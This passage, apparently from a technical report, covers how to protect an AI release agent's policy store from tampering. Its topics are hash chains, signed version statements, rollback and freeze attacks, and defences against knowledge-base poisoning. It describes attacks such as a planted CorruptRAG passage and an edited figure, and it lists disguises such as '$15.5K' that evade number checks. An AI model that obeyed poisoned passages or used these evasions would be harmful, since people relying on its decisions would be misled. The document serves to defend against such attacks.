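An employee now wants to hide that a release in February 2026 went out without review, so they change "one reviewer" in version 1 to "no reviewers". A checking program hashes the altered text and gets 2d88, but entry 1 contains 7c1e. If the employee corrects entry 1, its own fingerprint changes from 41d9 to c517, which no longer matches the 41d9 in entry 2. Correcting entry 2 moves the mismatch to entry 3.

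The employee can avoid detection by recalculating the rest of the chain, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The hash function is public and uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole history can do this. The new chain has no internal errors and ends in, say, 5f20. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 90bf, elsewhere can tell that the history has changed.

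Deleting the newest entries takes even less work. If somebody deletes entries 2 and 3, the store contains exactly the history it had in February 2026, when version 1 was in force, and every remaining fingerprint and signature is genuine.

| Change to the history | Chain without signatures | Chain with signed entries | Signed chain, with 90bf also kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit version 1 only | Detected | Detected | Detected |
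| Edit version 1 and recalculate the chain without the approver's key | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entries 2 and 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Approve a wrong figure with a valid key | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A matching fingerprint shows that the text is unaltered, and a signature from a key on the approved list shows that an authorised person approved it. Version 1 of a policy still passes both checks after it is withdrawn, because withdrawal doesn't change its text or invalidate its signature, so a separate check is needed to show that a version is the latest.

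### Rollback and freeze attacks

Software updaters face the same problem, because an attacker who can't forge a release can still offer an old one with known security holes. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for preventing such attacks. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers.

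The Update Framework's *Security* page describes two attacks that also apply to the release agent. In a rollback attack, the attacker serves a file older than one the client has already seen, such as version 1 to an agent that read version 2 yesterday. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the files the client already has. An agent that first read version 1 in February and still receives it in December has never seen version 2, so it cannot tell from its own records that the policy is out of date.

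An agent can detect a rollback by remembering the highest version number it has accepted. Detecting a freeze requires an expiry date. The Update Framework uses a signed statement of what is current, which a server renews frequently. An attacker who blocks new statements can replay the old one only until it expires. The full design uses four kinds of signed file:

- The root file lists the keys that may sign each of the other files.
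- A targets file lists the fingerprints and sizes of the documents. It can delegate part of the collection, so that the head of engineering's key counts only for deployment policies.
- The snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file. This stops an attacker from combining, for example, today's deployment policy with last year's list of exceptions.
- The timestamp file gives the version number and fingerprint of the snapshot file.

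The specification treats the documents themselves as opaque, so it works for a policy page as well as for an installer. A targets file can also include extra signed details, such as the date a version takes effect. Adapted to the release agent, the check would run as follows:

1. Record the time and load the trusted root file, first accepting any newer root files that the old and new keys have both signed.
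2. Fetch the timestamp file. Reject it if the signature is invalid, the file has expired or its version number is lower than the last one accepted.
3. Fetch the snapshot file and compare it with the timestamp file. Check its signature and expiry, and that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower number.
4. Fetch the targets file, make the same checks, and find the entry for the deployment policy.
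5. Fetch the policy and compare its fingerprint with that entry.

If the current entry contains b052, the fingerprint of version 2, an attacker who serves version 1 fails at the last step.

The lifetime of the timestamp file limits how long a freeze can last. Suppose each file is valid for L hours and the server issues a new one every R hours. An attacker who freezes the store just before version 2 comes out can keep version 1 in use for at most L hours. If the signing server breaks down, agents can continue for at least L − R hours. With L = 24 and R = 1, version 1 could stay in use for up to 24 hours, and the team would have at least 23 hours to repair the server. Reducing L to 2 would limit the freeze to two hours but could leave only one hour for repairs. These limits assume that the agent's clock is right and the attacker doesn't have the timestamp key.

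*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular signatures, or "heartbeats", "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a narrow threat. The case for them is stronger in a document store, because an expiry date also reveals when a stuck cache or a failed synchronisation job, rather than an attack, has left an agent with an old policy.

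The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because signing is automatic. The Update Framework describes the risk from its theft as minimal, since the thief can't approve new files. The risk is somewhat greater for the release agent because a thief could prolong a freeze until the snapshot file expires, so that file shouldn't have an expiry date years away. The keys that approve documents should stay offline, and the specification lets a team require several signatures, such as two out of three.

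Version numbers also make fast-forward attacks possible, in which someone who briefly controls the signing keys issues a file with an enormous version number, so that clients reject every later genuine file as a rollback. To recover, the owners replace the timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes clients discard the version numbers they had stored.

An agent that starts in a fresh container for every job has no stored version numbers, so it would accept any unexpired statement, including one from the morning before a policy change at noon. The last accepted numbers must therefore be stored where they survive restarts and the agent's own tools can't modify them. A bug in go-tuf, a client for the framework written in Go, had a similar effect. According to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the client ignored its previously trusted files for every role except root and compared new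 version numbers with zero, so the check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed this. A test that gave the client statement 9, then a valid, unexpired statement 8, and checked whether it rejected the second would have caught the bug.

### Keeping the latest fingerprint outside the store

An expiring statement protects an agent when it reads. An auditor checking whether anyone has rewritten the history needs a copy of the latest fingerprint, kept where the store's administrators can't change it. That could be write-once storage that another department controls, a public append-only log or an external auditor's files.

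Suppose the company sends 90bf to its auditor in September. In December, the auditor recalculates the chain and looks for 90bf at entry 3. A rewritten chain has 5f20 there, and a shortened one has no entry 3. If the company has added genuine entries since September, 90bf is still at entry 3 and the new entries follow from it.

The anchor protects only the entries that came before it. Someone with access to both the store and the signing keys could rewrite everything after September, so the company should send a new fingerprint after each approval. It should also have the release agent log the fingerprint of the entry it relies on. Otherwise, a dishonest administrator could maintain two histories, showing one to the agent and the other to the auditor.

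A company that starts with an unversioned store has no old fingerprints, so the first entry in its new chain can establish only what the store contained on the day the chain began. If somebody had altered a document before then, the chain would preserve the altered text. The document's owner therefore needs to check the text against emails, printed copies or old backups before signing it.

### ContextNest's design, from draft to audit trail

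ContextNest, the specification by Sulpovar and colleagues, combines document histories with a history of the whole store. For the deployment policy, it would work like this:

1. An engineer writes version 2 as a text file with a header for its status, version number, author and date. The status is "draft", so agents can't retrieve it.
2. The software finds the person responsible for the document. An assignment to the document itself takes priority over one to its folder, then to a tag, then to the whole store. In governed mode, the optional setting that requires approval, only a reviewer who didn't write version 2 can change its status to "published". The server enforces this, so a modified client program can't skip it.
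3. Each version has an entry in the document's own hash chain. Besides the previous fingerprint and the content's fingerprint, the entry's fingerprint covers the version number, the editor and the time of the edit.
4. Publication creates a checkpoint, which lists every published document in the store with its version number and chain fingerprint. Each checkpoint also includes the fingerprint of the one before.
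5. When an agent reads the policy, the software records the document's address, version, author and last edit, along with the current checkpoint and the time of access.

If the trace shows that the release agent read version 1 at checkpoint 41 on 10 February, an auditor can restore the store as it was at that checkpoint and see the other policies that applied, which matters if the deployment policy refers to them. To save space, the software stores the first version and every tenth version in full. It stores the others as differences, so restoring a version may mean replaying several edits.

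Checkpoints also help detect missing entries. If somebody deletes version 2 from the policy's chain, the chain no longer matches the latest checkpoint, which still lists version 2 and its fingerprint.

Sulpovar and colleagues consider four attackers: one who edits a published text, one who changes its author, date or place in the sequence, one who forges a checkpoint, and one who gets an agent to read an outdated version. ContextNest counters the fourth by returning the latest published version by default and recording what the agent read, though the record may expose the problem only afterwards. The specification has no expiring statement of which version is current, so an agent cut off from updates would have no signal to stop using an outdated one.

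The claims about tampering are also too strong. Sulpovar and colleagues assume that attackers can write to the version histories, yet conclude that a later change will break the chain. That is true only if the attacker leaves some of the fingerprints unchanged. The fingerprints use no secret key, so somebody who can write to every file can recalculate the document chains and the checkpoints together. They concede in their limitations that a person with write access can modify both content and fingerprints. Their planned tamper test includes six kinds of attack, and they expect full detection of all but one, a coordinated edit across two related histories. The test was scheduled but had not been run when the paper appeared in June 2026.

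The recovery procedure could help an attacker hide a change. If the checkpoint log is lost, the software can rebuild it from the document histories. An attacker could shorten the policy's history, delete the log, and wait for an administrator to rebuild it. The new log would then match the shortened history. Signing each checkpoint and sending its fingerprint to an outside party would address most of these weaknesses, and one fingerprint would cover the whole store.

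Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The history credits one author per version, even if several people wrote it.
- The reviewer rule is part of the server. A simple program that reads the files directly has to respect only the difference between drafts and published documents.
- The audit trace names the account that made a request but can't prove which agent was using it.
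- Confidentiality and availability are outside the design's scope.

Live data, such as the current list of open incidents, may have changed by the time of an audit. By default, the trace keeps only a fingerprint of the result. The specification adds an optional "staged" copy of the data, but the reference software doesn't implement it yet. The paper suggests that this copy would let an auditor reconstruct the evidence six months later, but by default the software would delete it after 30 days unless somebody had pinned it or promoted it to a permanent document. A company with a six-month audit cycle would need a longer retention period.

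### What ordinary storage tools provide

Many teams already have a tool that keeps old versions. None of the common types covers all three guarantees without extra work.

| Tool | Is the text unaltered? | Did an authorised person approve it? | Is it the latest version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Each commit's fingerprint covers the files and the previous commits | Signed commits and mandatory reviews can show this, if the team turns them on | A copy may be out of date, and an administrator can move a branch back |
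| Versioned object storage, such as Amazon S3 | It keeps overwritten copies, and a retention lock can prevent their deletion | It controls who may upload, but an upload isn't an approval | It returns the newest upload by default |
| Data-lake snapshots, such as Delta Lake or Apache Iceberg | Queries can read an earlier state until a cleanup job removes its files | The commit history shows changes to tables, not approval of policies | It returns the latest table state by default |
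| Vector databases with versions or backups | They can restore an earlier state of the index | Only if the team adds and protects its own approval field | Only if the team adds and enforces its own status field |

Git comes closest for text documents. Its commits form a kind of hash chain, so rewriting an old commit changes the fingerprint of every later one. Sulpovar and colleagues say it provides provenance, version identity and integrity, but not a record of what an agent read. The provenance is limited because a committer can set the author name to anything. A team that relies on Git should require signed commits and restrict who can rewrite the main branch. Many older repositories also use SHA-1, and researchers have produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Git supports SHA-256 as an alternative.

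Some object storage services offer a retention lock. In S3's strictest mode, not even the account's owner can delete a locked version before its retention period ends. This makes it a good place for an outside anchor, provided that a separate team controls the account. But anyone with upload rights can still add a newer version. If the agent always reads the newest version, it will receive a forged version 3 even though version 2 is still locked.

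Data lakes and vector databases keep versions of tables or indexes, not of individual policies. An earlier state of the index might contain version 1 of the deployment policy, version 4 of the travel policy and a draft, with nothing to show which was in force. Cleanup jobs may also delete old states after days or weeks, long before an auditor asks about them. Sulpovar and colleagues similarly criticize DVC and lakeFS, two tools that bring version control to datasets and data lakes, for versioning files without recording approval status or document type. Sulpovar has a financial interest in the company behind ContextNest, but a team can easily check this criticism against its own configuration.

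The release agent's owners could keep the policy in Git, require the head of engineering's signature on each new version, and have a server issue a daily statement of which versions are in force. They would use the vector database only to find the right passage. They could also store each new fingerprint in locked object storage under the audit department's account. Defaults differ between products and releases, so the owners should check the signing, deletion and retention settings in the version they run.

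### What official and industry guidance asks for

On 3 August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its latest Top 10 for applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth place, and vector and embedding weaknesses from eighth to ninth. Three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a community vote and the rest from 7,714 recorded incidents, so the lower ranks are not evidence that poisoning has become less common.

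Eric (2026) writes in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), a post on a Taiwanese technology site, that the 2026 poisoning entry covers ingestion, transformation and storage as well as training. A planted policy can therefore count as poisoning even if no model trains on it.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommended data version control to track changes in datasets and detect manipulation. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* called for verified sources, audits of the knowledge base's integrity and immutable retrieval logs. Invicti reports that the vector entry's scope is unchanged in 2026. Signatures, hash chains and audit traces are ways to meet these recommendations, but a team could adopt all of them and still serve an outdated version of a document, because none establishes which version is current.

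An information sheet on AI data security from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends digital signatures, provenance tracking, encryption, secure storage and trust infrastructure. It covers data used in developing, testing and operating AI systems, so its advice is relevant to retrieved documents as well as training data.

RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a guide to AI security, lists document hashing, digital signatures and certificates among the ways to check a document. It draws mostly on material from vendors and consultancies, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that the methods work. It also suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation. These scores can't replace a signature, because an attacker can invent an affiliation, as in the AuthChain attack.

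An assessor should test whether the controls work, not only whether the team has them. On a copy of the store, four tests cover most of the failures described above:

- Change one word in version 1 and recalculate the whole chain. The check against the signatures or the outside anchor should fail.
- Delete the newest entries. The check against the anchor should fail even though the remaining signatures are valid.
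- Give the agent an older, unexpired statement after a newer one. It should refuse the older statement.
- Stop the signing server until the last statement expires. The agent should hold releases and alert somebody, not fall back on its saved copy.

### Valid signatures on the wrong rule

The signed statement of what is current can exclude a revoked document whose signature is still valid, but only if the owner records the revocation and the software checks every passage against the statement. Copies in the index are a particular risk. Eric tested this with a refund policy whose period an external editor had changed from 30 days to 180 without a review. After the owner revoked the changed version at the source, all five test queries still retrieved it until the index was rebuilt. The search method always returned the same passage for the same question, so the five queries amount to little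 more than one demonstration. However, a chunk of the properly signed version 1 would remain in the index in the same way, and its fingerprint would still match.

Someone with a valid key, whether an insider or a thief, is harder to stop, because even the daily statement would list their one-reviewer version as current. If a second person must also sign, the attacker has to steal another key or deceive another approver. If the attacker manages that, every cryptographic check passes, and the only sign of the attack is the change from two reviewers to one.

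## Checking the content when the signature is valid

An insider with a valid key could publish a version 3 of the deployment policy that changes only "two reviewers" to "one reviewer". The software could then detect the error only by comparing the rule with something outside the document, such as another source, the other retrieved passages or the model's knowledge.

Many published filters make this comparison with embeddings, which works only if a false passage's embedding is some distance from those of the true ones. The method fails when only a single number has been changed, just as ordinary search fails to separate versions 1 and 2.

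### Why embeddings miss a changed number

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) measured how much changing a figure moves the embedding of government text such as tax guidance. Across 174 pairs of passages that differed only in a figure, the cosine similarity was about 0.999, an angle of less than three degrees. Even raising a deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 barely moved the embedding, because the passage was still about the same deduction. A filter that removes outliers will therefore treat the original and the altered passage almost identically.

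An earlier version of the same paper instead used embeddings to catch insiders, on the argument that even a change from $15,000 to $15,500 would shift a document away from the consensus. Patil then tested an insider who edited single numbers in 20 documents already in the store. The detector examined only new documents, so it caught none of the edits, and the attack succeeded for 17.5% of 200 questions. Examining the old documents as well wouldn't have helped, since the average similarity between original and edited text was 0.9964, too high to trigger any of the detector's thresholds.

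*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence. It tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer should be closer to the question. On average it was closer 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and for four-digit numbers the models scored exactly 50%. The sentences were synthetic and financial. The test measures whether an embedding reflects what a number means, which isn't quite the same as whether the embedding changes when the number does, but a detector needs both.

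Patil also offers a proof, which is weaker than the measurements. Many embedding models compute a vector hᵢ for each of a passage's n tokens and average them. If an edit changes m tokens and only their vectors move, the embedding e can shift by at most

‖e′ − e‖ ≤ (m/n) × max ‖h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖.

Modern embedding models compute each token's vector from the text around it, so changing one number can move the vectors of all 200 tokens in a passage. Deng and colleagues chose such models for their study because they encode numbers in context. The m/n limit, under which a two-token edit to that passage would move the embedding at most 1% as far as it moves the edited tokens' own vectors, therefore doesn't apply. The measured similarities show that the total shift is still small in practice, at least for this kind of text. A team can repeat the measurement on its own policies in a few minutes by embedding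 a page, changing one figure and embedding it again.

### Comparing each figure with other sources

The revised RAGShield leaves embeddings aside and compares the numbers directly:

1. Text patterns find each number in a document, and two passes over the surrounding text identify what it describes. The result is a claim with an entity, an attribute, a value and a unit, such as (standard deduction, single filers, 15,000, US dollars).
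2. A registry stores each claim together with the sources that contain it.
3. When a search returns a passage, the software extracts the passage's claims and looks them up. It marks a claim as disputed or suspicious if the value disagrees with other sources.
4. A calendar lists when official figures normally change. The US tax agency, the IRS, usually publishes new amounts in October or November, so a change at another time triggers an alert for manual review.
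5. If a claim fails, the software replaces the passage with the most trusted one that contains the consensus value.

Suppose an insider at the agency changes the standard deduction in one signed publication from $15,000 to $15,500 in March. Two other publications in the registry still give $15,000, and March is outside the usual period for changes. The software therefore withholds the altered passage and gives the model one with $15,000. The check detects a difference of $500 as easily as one of $50,000. Patil estimates that the check adds about eight milliseconds to a query.

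The main test used 2,742 passages from real IRS documents and 430 attacks generated from the figures in them. None of the attacks succeeded against RAGShield (95% interval 0% to 1%), while 81.6% succeeded against a defence based on embeddings. In a smaller test with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the altered documents led to wrong answers to all eight questions without RAGShield and to one with it. That error, about a Medicare premium, occurred because the software failed to match "$185" with "$185.00".

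### When the law changes in July

The standard deduction also shows how this check can go wrong. President Trump signed a tax law on 4 July 2025 that increased the deduction for that same year, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Standard tax deductions for 2025 bumped up by one big bill* (2025). The amount for single filers rose from $15,000 to $15,750, according to Bradford Tax Institute's *OBBBA Boosts Standard Deductions* (2025). In July, the first document with the correct new amount would have disagreed with every other source in the registry and arrived three months before the expected period. Both facts would have counted against it in RAGShield's check, as in the insider case, and RAGShield might have replaced it with a passage containing the old amount.

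The paper's own examples have this problem. It gives $15,000 as the correct deduction, although the law had replaced that amount before the paper appeared in 2026. One of the eight test questions is about the gift-tax exclusion, with $18,000 as the correct answer and $19,000 as the attacker's. The IRS (2025) lists the exclusion as $19,000 for both 2025 and 2026, so if the question is about either year, RAGShield passed this test by rejecting the right figure.

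A registry of claims can itself become an unversioned store. Each value needs to be recorded with the period it applies to, and someone with authority must be able to enter a change at any time of year. With those additions, an agent that sees a value change at an unexpected time of year has reason to ask a person rather than prefer the old value.

### What the 430 attacks leave out

Patil generated the attacks only from claims that had a second source, so the 0% result doesn't apply to figures that appear in a single document, as many internal rules do. Patil also reimplemented the competing defences from their published descriptions, and the original software might do better than the 81.6% reported.

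The test of false alarms was too easy because it used only passages without tax claims, which gave the registry nothing to check. Real collections contain many innocent contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that searches a whole collection for conflicting statements and passes them to a person. The agent was used to estimate that about 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. Patil expects a store of 100,000 government documents to yield about 50,000 claims. At Wikipedia's rate, about 1,650 of them would conflict with something else in the store even without an attack.

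Against an adversary who knows the method, RAGShield detected 69.1% of 139 attempts. This average hides a sharp split between seven ways of disguising a number:

| Disguise | Attempts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike digits from other alphabets | 24 | All |
| A relative claim ("increased by") | 24 | All |
| A claim split across sentences | 24 | All |
| A footnote that overrides the figure | 24 | All |
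| A number written in words | 3 | None |
| A percentage of last year's amount | 16 | None |
| An abbreviation such as "$15.5K" | 24 | None |

The 69.1% figure depends on how many attempts of each kind the test included. An attacker who knows the method would write "$15.5K" and succeed every time. The release agent's policy has its numbers written as words ("one reviewer" and "two reviewers"), so RAGShield's patterns would miss the rule even if no one tried to hide it.

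A language model could extract such claims, which Patil proposes as future work. Patil objects to letting the model compare them as well, citing error rates of 10% to 30% on simple number comparisons. That figure is probably out of date for the best current models. The other objection still holds, because an attacker can write a passage that gets the model to accept the new amount as a legitimate adjustment. Ordinary code doesn't have this weakness because it compares only the two extracted values.

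The last weakness is that RAGShield relies on a majority of sources being correct. In a separate test with three sources per claim, it detected 83% of attacks when all three were clean, 88% when the attacker had altered two and 46% when the attacker had altered all three. RAGShield can still detect attacks when most sources are altered because any disagreement can raise an alarm. But as Patil acknowledges, correction no longer works, since the consensus is then the false value and step 5 could replace a true passage with a false one.

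For the release agent, the majority can be wrong even if the insider alters only one document:

| Source | Reviewers required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment policy, version 3 | One | The insider changed it |
| Onboarding guide | One | Somebody copied it from version 1 and never updated it |
| Settings of the release server | Two | An administrator updated them when version 2 came out |

A simple count favours one reviewer by two to one. If the registry had excluded the guide as out of date, the count would be tied, and a person would have to check. The registry therefore has to record which documents are in force before it can treat their agreement as evidence. It also has to record which ones are copies, because ten pages that repeat one policy are only one source.

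### Letting the retrieved passages vote

Other defences need no registry. They compare the passages that the search returns and trust what most of them support. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version, RobustRAG. It splits the retrieved passages into groups, asks the model to answer from each group separately, and builds the final answer from keywords that occur in enough of those answers. A planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer, however persuasive it is.

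This design allows a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions, even against an attacker who knows the defence. They mostly assume one malicious passage among ten.

The guarantee is only possible if the useful genuine passages outnumber the malicious ones. Suppose the release agent's search returns version 3 of the policy, a rollback runbook, a release calendar and two pages about test systems. Only version 3 mentions the number of reviewers, so the insider's version wins the vote unopposed. Requiring several supporting passages would also block genuine new policies. If old copies of version 1 had remained in the store, they would have outvoted version 2 on the day it came out.

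Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reader can't answer reliably from the passages alone once most of them are malicious. They don't use rankings or timestamps to decide which passages to trust, because an attacker can manipulate both.

### Removing the outlier, or removing the crowd

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, look for the passage that disagrees with the majority without asking the model to answer from each one. A separate encoder processes the question alone, giving an internal state h₀, and then the question with each passage, giving hᵢ. The shift hᵢ − h₀ represents what passage i contributes. The software limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average, which removes the topic that all the passages share. It then finds the geometric median of the remaining vectors zᵢ,

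c = the point x that minimises Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖,

which a minority of extreme vectors can't pull far. Each passage gets a score based on its direction relative to c and to its nearest neighbours, and at most half of the passages, those closest to the consensus, go to the model.

With the defence and one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded on at most 11% of questions across three models, three question sets and three kinds of attack, compared with 24% to 65% without a defence. Discarding half the evidence reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when there was no attack, from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA. The defence stopped working as the number of planted passages approached half, and with four or more of ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one.

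Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every planted passage if these are in the minority and their vectors are clearly separated from those of the genuine passages. They argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that an attacker can't erase by rewording, but their proof doesn't assume that every false document is separated in this way. They tested attacks that used specially written passages, but not a genuine page with one altered figure, and Patil's measurements give reason to doubt that the separation would hold for such a page.

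Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from the opposite suspicion. An attacker who plants several passages for one question tends to produce texts that resemble each other, so their filter removes the tightest group of similar passages. It retrieves ten candidates, merges near-duplicates, sorts the rest into clusters and deletes the cluster with the highest value of

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) / spread.

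Against five passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, this defense held the attack's success rate to between 1% and 8% on average, depending on the question set. But the filter deletes only clusters of three or more, so it won't delete a lone false document. If the policy, a runbook and a training page all gave the correct rule in similar words, it might delete all three.

Merging near-duplicates risks discarding the wrong version of a document. Jiao and colleagues treat two passages as duplicates at a cosine similarity of 0.98 and keep the one that the search ranked higher. Patil's altered pairs scored well above that, although with a different embedding model. Merging could therefore keep only version 2 or only version 3, depending on which matches the question better. Any pipeline that removes duplicates should compare document and version identifiers first.

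When most of the retrieved passages closely agree, RAGSentinel would keep them, while GuardRAG might delete them. Each rule suits the attack its designers had in mind. Neither can use agreement alone to distinguish independent confirmation from copies of one page or the work of one attacker.

### Three filters in a row

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines several weaker signals to filter the top 50 search results in three layers. The first layer embeds the results again with a different model and keeps the largest cluster. The second discards any passage whose opening nearly repeats the question, as in PoisonedRAG. The third, which is optional, prompts a language model for an answer based only on its training and drops passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update.

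With five planted passages per question, the first two layers reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the check for repeated questions, which alone reduced the rate on Natural Questions to 4%. An attacker can avoid that check by rewording the question. The reworded passages ranked almost as high in the search, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions with the first two layers was 32%. The optional layer reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

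In re-tests on 30 questions, TRIS did not clearly outperform two older defences, RobustRAG and TrustRAG, when those defences had better settings. Bin Munir and colleagues withdrew their claim that TRIS handles reworded attacks better than TrustRAG, and instead stress the lower cost of their default setup.

Several of the conditions don't suit the release agent. With only five search results, a common setting, the attacks succeeded for 85% to 93% of the questions, because clustering so few passages is unreliable. The optional layer, like Astute RAG, depends on what the model learned in training. It made no judgement on any of ten questions about events after that training, and let every passage through to the next step. It would probably do the same with an internal policy. The layer also makes an exception for evidence of a legitimate change, which a forged update is written to resemble.

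### Changing how the agent reads

In May 2026, Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, asked whether the agent's design could provide some protection without a dedicated filter. The study planted one false passage for each of 921 questions in a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and compared four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini:

- Single search puts the top ten passages into one prompt.
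- Repeated search lets an agent decide what to look up and when to stop.
- Debate gives each of ten passages to a separate agent, lets the agents argue, and has another model combine their answers.
- Recursive reading collects every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600, and lets the model write code to search and compare them.

The false passage was either a plain wrong statement or a CorruptRAG text, which dismisses the true answer as outdated. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the false passage.

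| Design | Correct without an attack | Plain false passage succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Repeated search | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Moving from a single search to repeated searches cut the success of a plain false passage by more than two-thirds and raised the median answer time from 6 seconds to 11. That is worth the extra five seconds for a team worried mainly about honest mistakes on a well-covered topic. Recursive reading resisted CorruptRAG best but took about 80 seconds. Korn can't say how much of its advantage comes from better comparison and how much from the quantity of genuine text around one false passage. No company has 2,600 passages about its reviewer rule, so if the advantage comes from quantity, recursive reading would protect the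 release agent less.

The debate result is less informative because Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack. This is far worse than in the original work, perhaps because the implementations differ.

Repeated searching is also vulnerable to a well-worded forgery. When the repeated-search agent gave the attacker's answer to a CorruptRAG question, it repeated phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data" from the planted text in 63% of responses, compared with 34% for the single search. In those responses, the agent adopted the attacker's reason for ignoring contrary evidence, despite having more chances to find that evidence.

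Korn kept only questions for which the search found a correct passage before the attack, and left that passage in the store. But an insider who edits the only page with the rule removes the evidence these designs depend on, so more searches for the number of reviewers will return version 3 again.

### Where to put the check

Version control handles unauthorised edits, old versions and outsiders' forgeries more reliably than a content filter. A team that uses voting for these jobs is estimating what its store could record, and it will sometimes lose a genuine update.

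Voting makes more sense for material that the company doesn't control. Nobody keeps a list of approved versions for the public web, but many facts there have several independent sources, so the true passages may be in the majority. An agent that reads both kinds of material could apply a consensus filter to web pages but not to the company's own policies.

Content checks are useful in a versioned store when an authorised person publishes the wrong rule, whether through malice or a typing error. The best time to run them is before publication, because the store then has the previous version to compare with. An ordinary text comparison of versions 2 and 3 finds the change from "two" to "one" every time. It would also find changes disguised by writing numbers as "$15.5K", in words or as percentages, all of which RAGShield failed to detect.

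The publishing software could list every changed number, date, exception and "not" on a separate screen, and prompt a second approver to confirm each one and give a reason. It could then check the changes against a second source, chosen in advance because different people maintain it. For the deployment policy, that might be the release server's settings. If the policy requires one reviewer and the server requires two, publication waits until the owners of both agree on the number.

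This procedure lets a genuine change through on the same day, which a vote among old documents would not. The procedure depends on the second approver reading the list. An insider can hide one important change among 40 harmless ones, so changes to the rules that control what an agent may do, such as the number of reviewers, should appear at the top of the list or go through separately.

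## Checking again before the agent acts

Even with a status filter and valid signatures, a policy can change between the time an agent approves a release and the time the release goes out. Suppose the release agent reads version 1 of the deployment policy at 10:00, while it is still in force, and approves a release that has one reviewer. Version 2, which requires two reviewers, takes effect at 10:05, but the release still goes out at 10:07 with one.

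This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks a condition but acts after the condition has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the flaw in agents based on language models. They rewrote prompts, monitored for risky sequences of tool calls, and combined the check and the action into a single tool. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures together cut the share of flawed runs on a 66-task benchmark from 12% to 8%.

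The longer the gap between an agent reading a policy and acting on it, the more likely the policy is to change in between. If a policy changes c times a year at unpredictable moments and the gap is d days, the chance of a change is roughly c × d / 365. With two changes a year, that is about 1 in 37,500 for a gap of seven minutes, and about 1 in 61 if the approved release waits three days for a free slot. An attacker who can delay an approval can hold it until the policy changes.

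### Tying the approval to a version

The release server can close most of this gap if each approval names the exact text behind it:

1. When the agent reads the policy, the software around the model records the document's name, version and fingerprint: deployment policy, version 1, 7c1e.
2. The agent's approval carries this record and the identifier of the release.
3. At 10:07 the release server asks the policy store which version is in force, and the store returns version 2, b052.
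4. The identifiers differ, so the server refuses the release and the agent has to read the policy again. It now finds that it needs a second reviewer.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the general rule that a component using a stored permission or cached data (the consumer) must establish that the permission or data is still valid at the moment of use. An earlier record of an approval or cancellation isn't enough to establish this.

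In a test of DSH, an approval system for agents, one session asked to write to a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, a second session got its own approval and changed the file. When the first approval came through, the software checked the user, path, operation and permission version, but not whether the file had changed, and it overwrote the newer content. Only one live run reached this situation, so the test doesn't show how often the failure happens.

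The repair stores the file's revision number in each approval and compares it with the current number at dispatch. In 300 controlled cases, it gave these results:

| State of the file | Cases | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed since the approval | 160 | 160 newer versions overwritten | None overwritten |
| Unchanged | 40 | 40 writes applied | 40 writes applied |
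| Changed, then approved again | 100 | 100 writes applied | 100 writes applied |

Comparing two numbers should work perfectly in a controlled test, so the more useful result is that all 140 valid writes succeeded.

The comparison and the write must form one indivisible step, or another change can happen between them. This is harder for the release agent, because the policy and the release are in different systems. Announcing changes in advance would help. If the head of engineering publishes version 2 at 10:05 with a start time of 11:00, the release server can load that time beforehand and switch rules at 11:00 without a last-second query.

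### Plans that pass between agents

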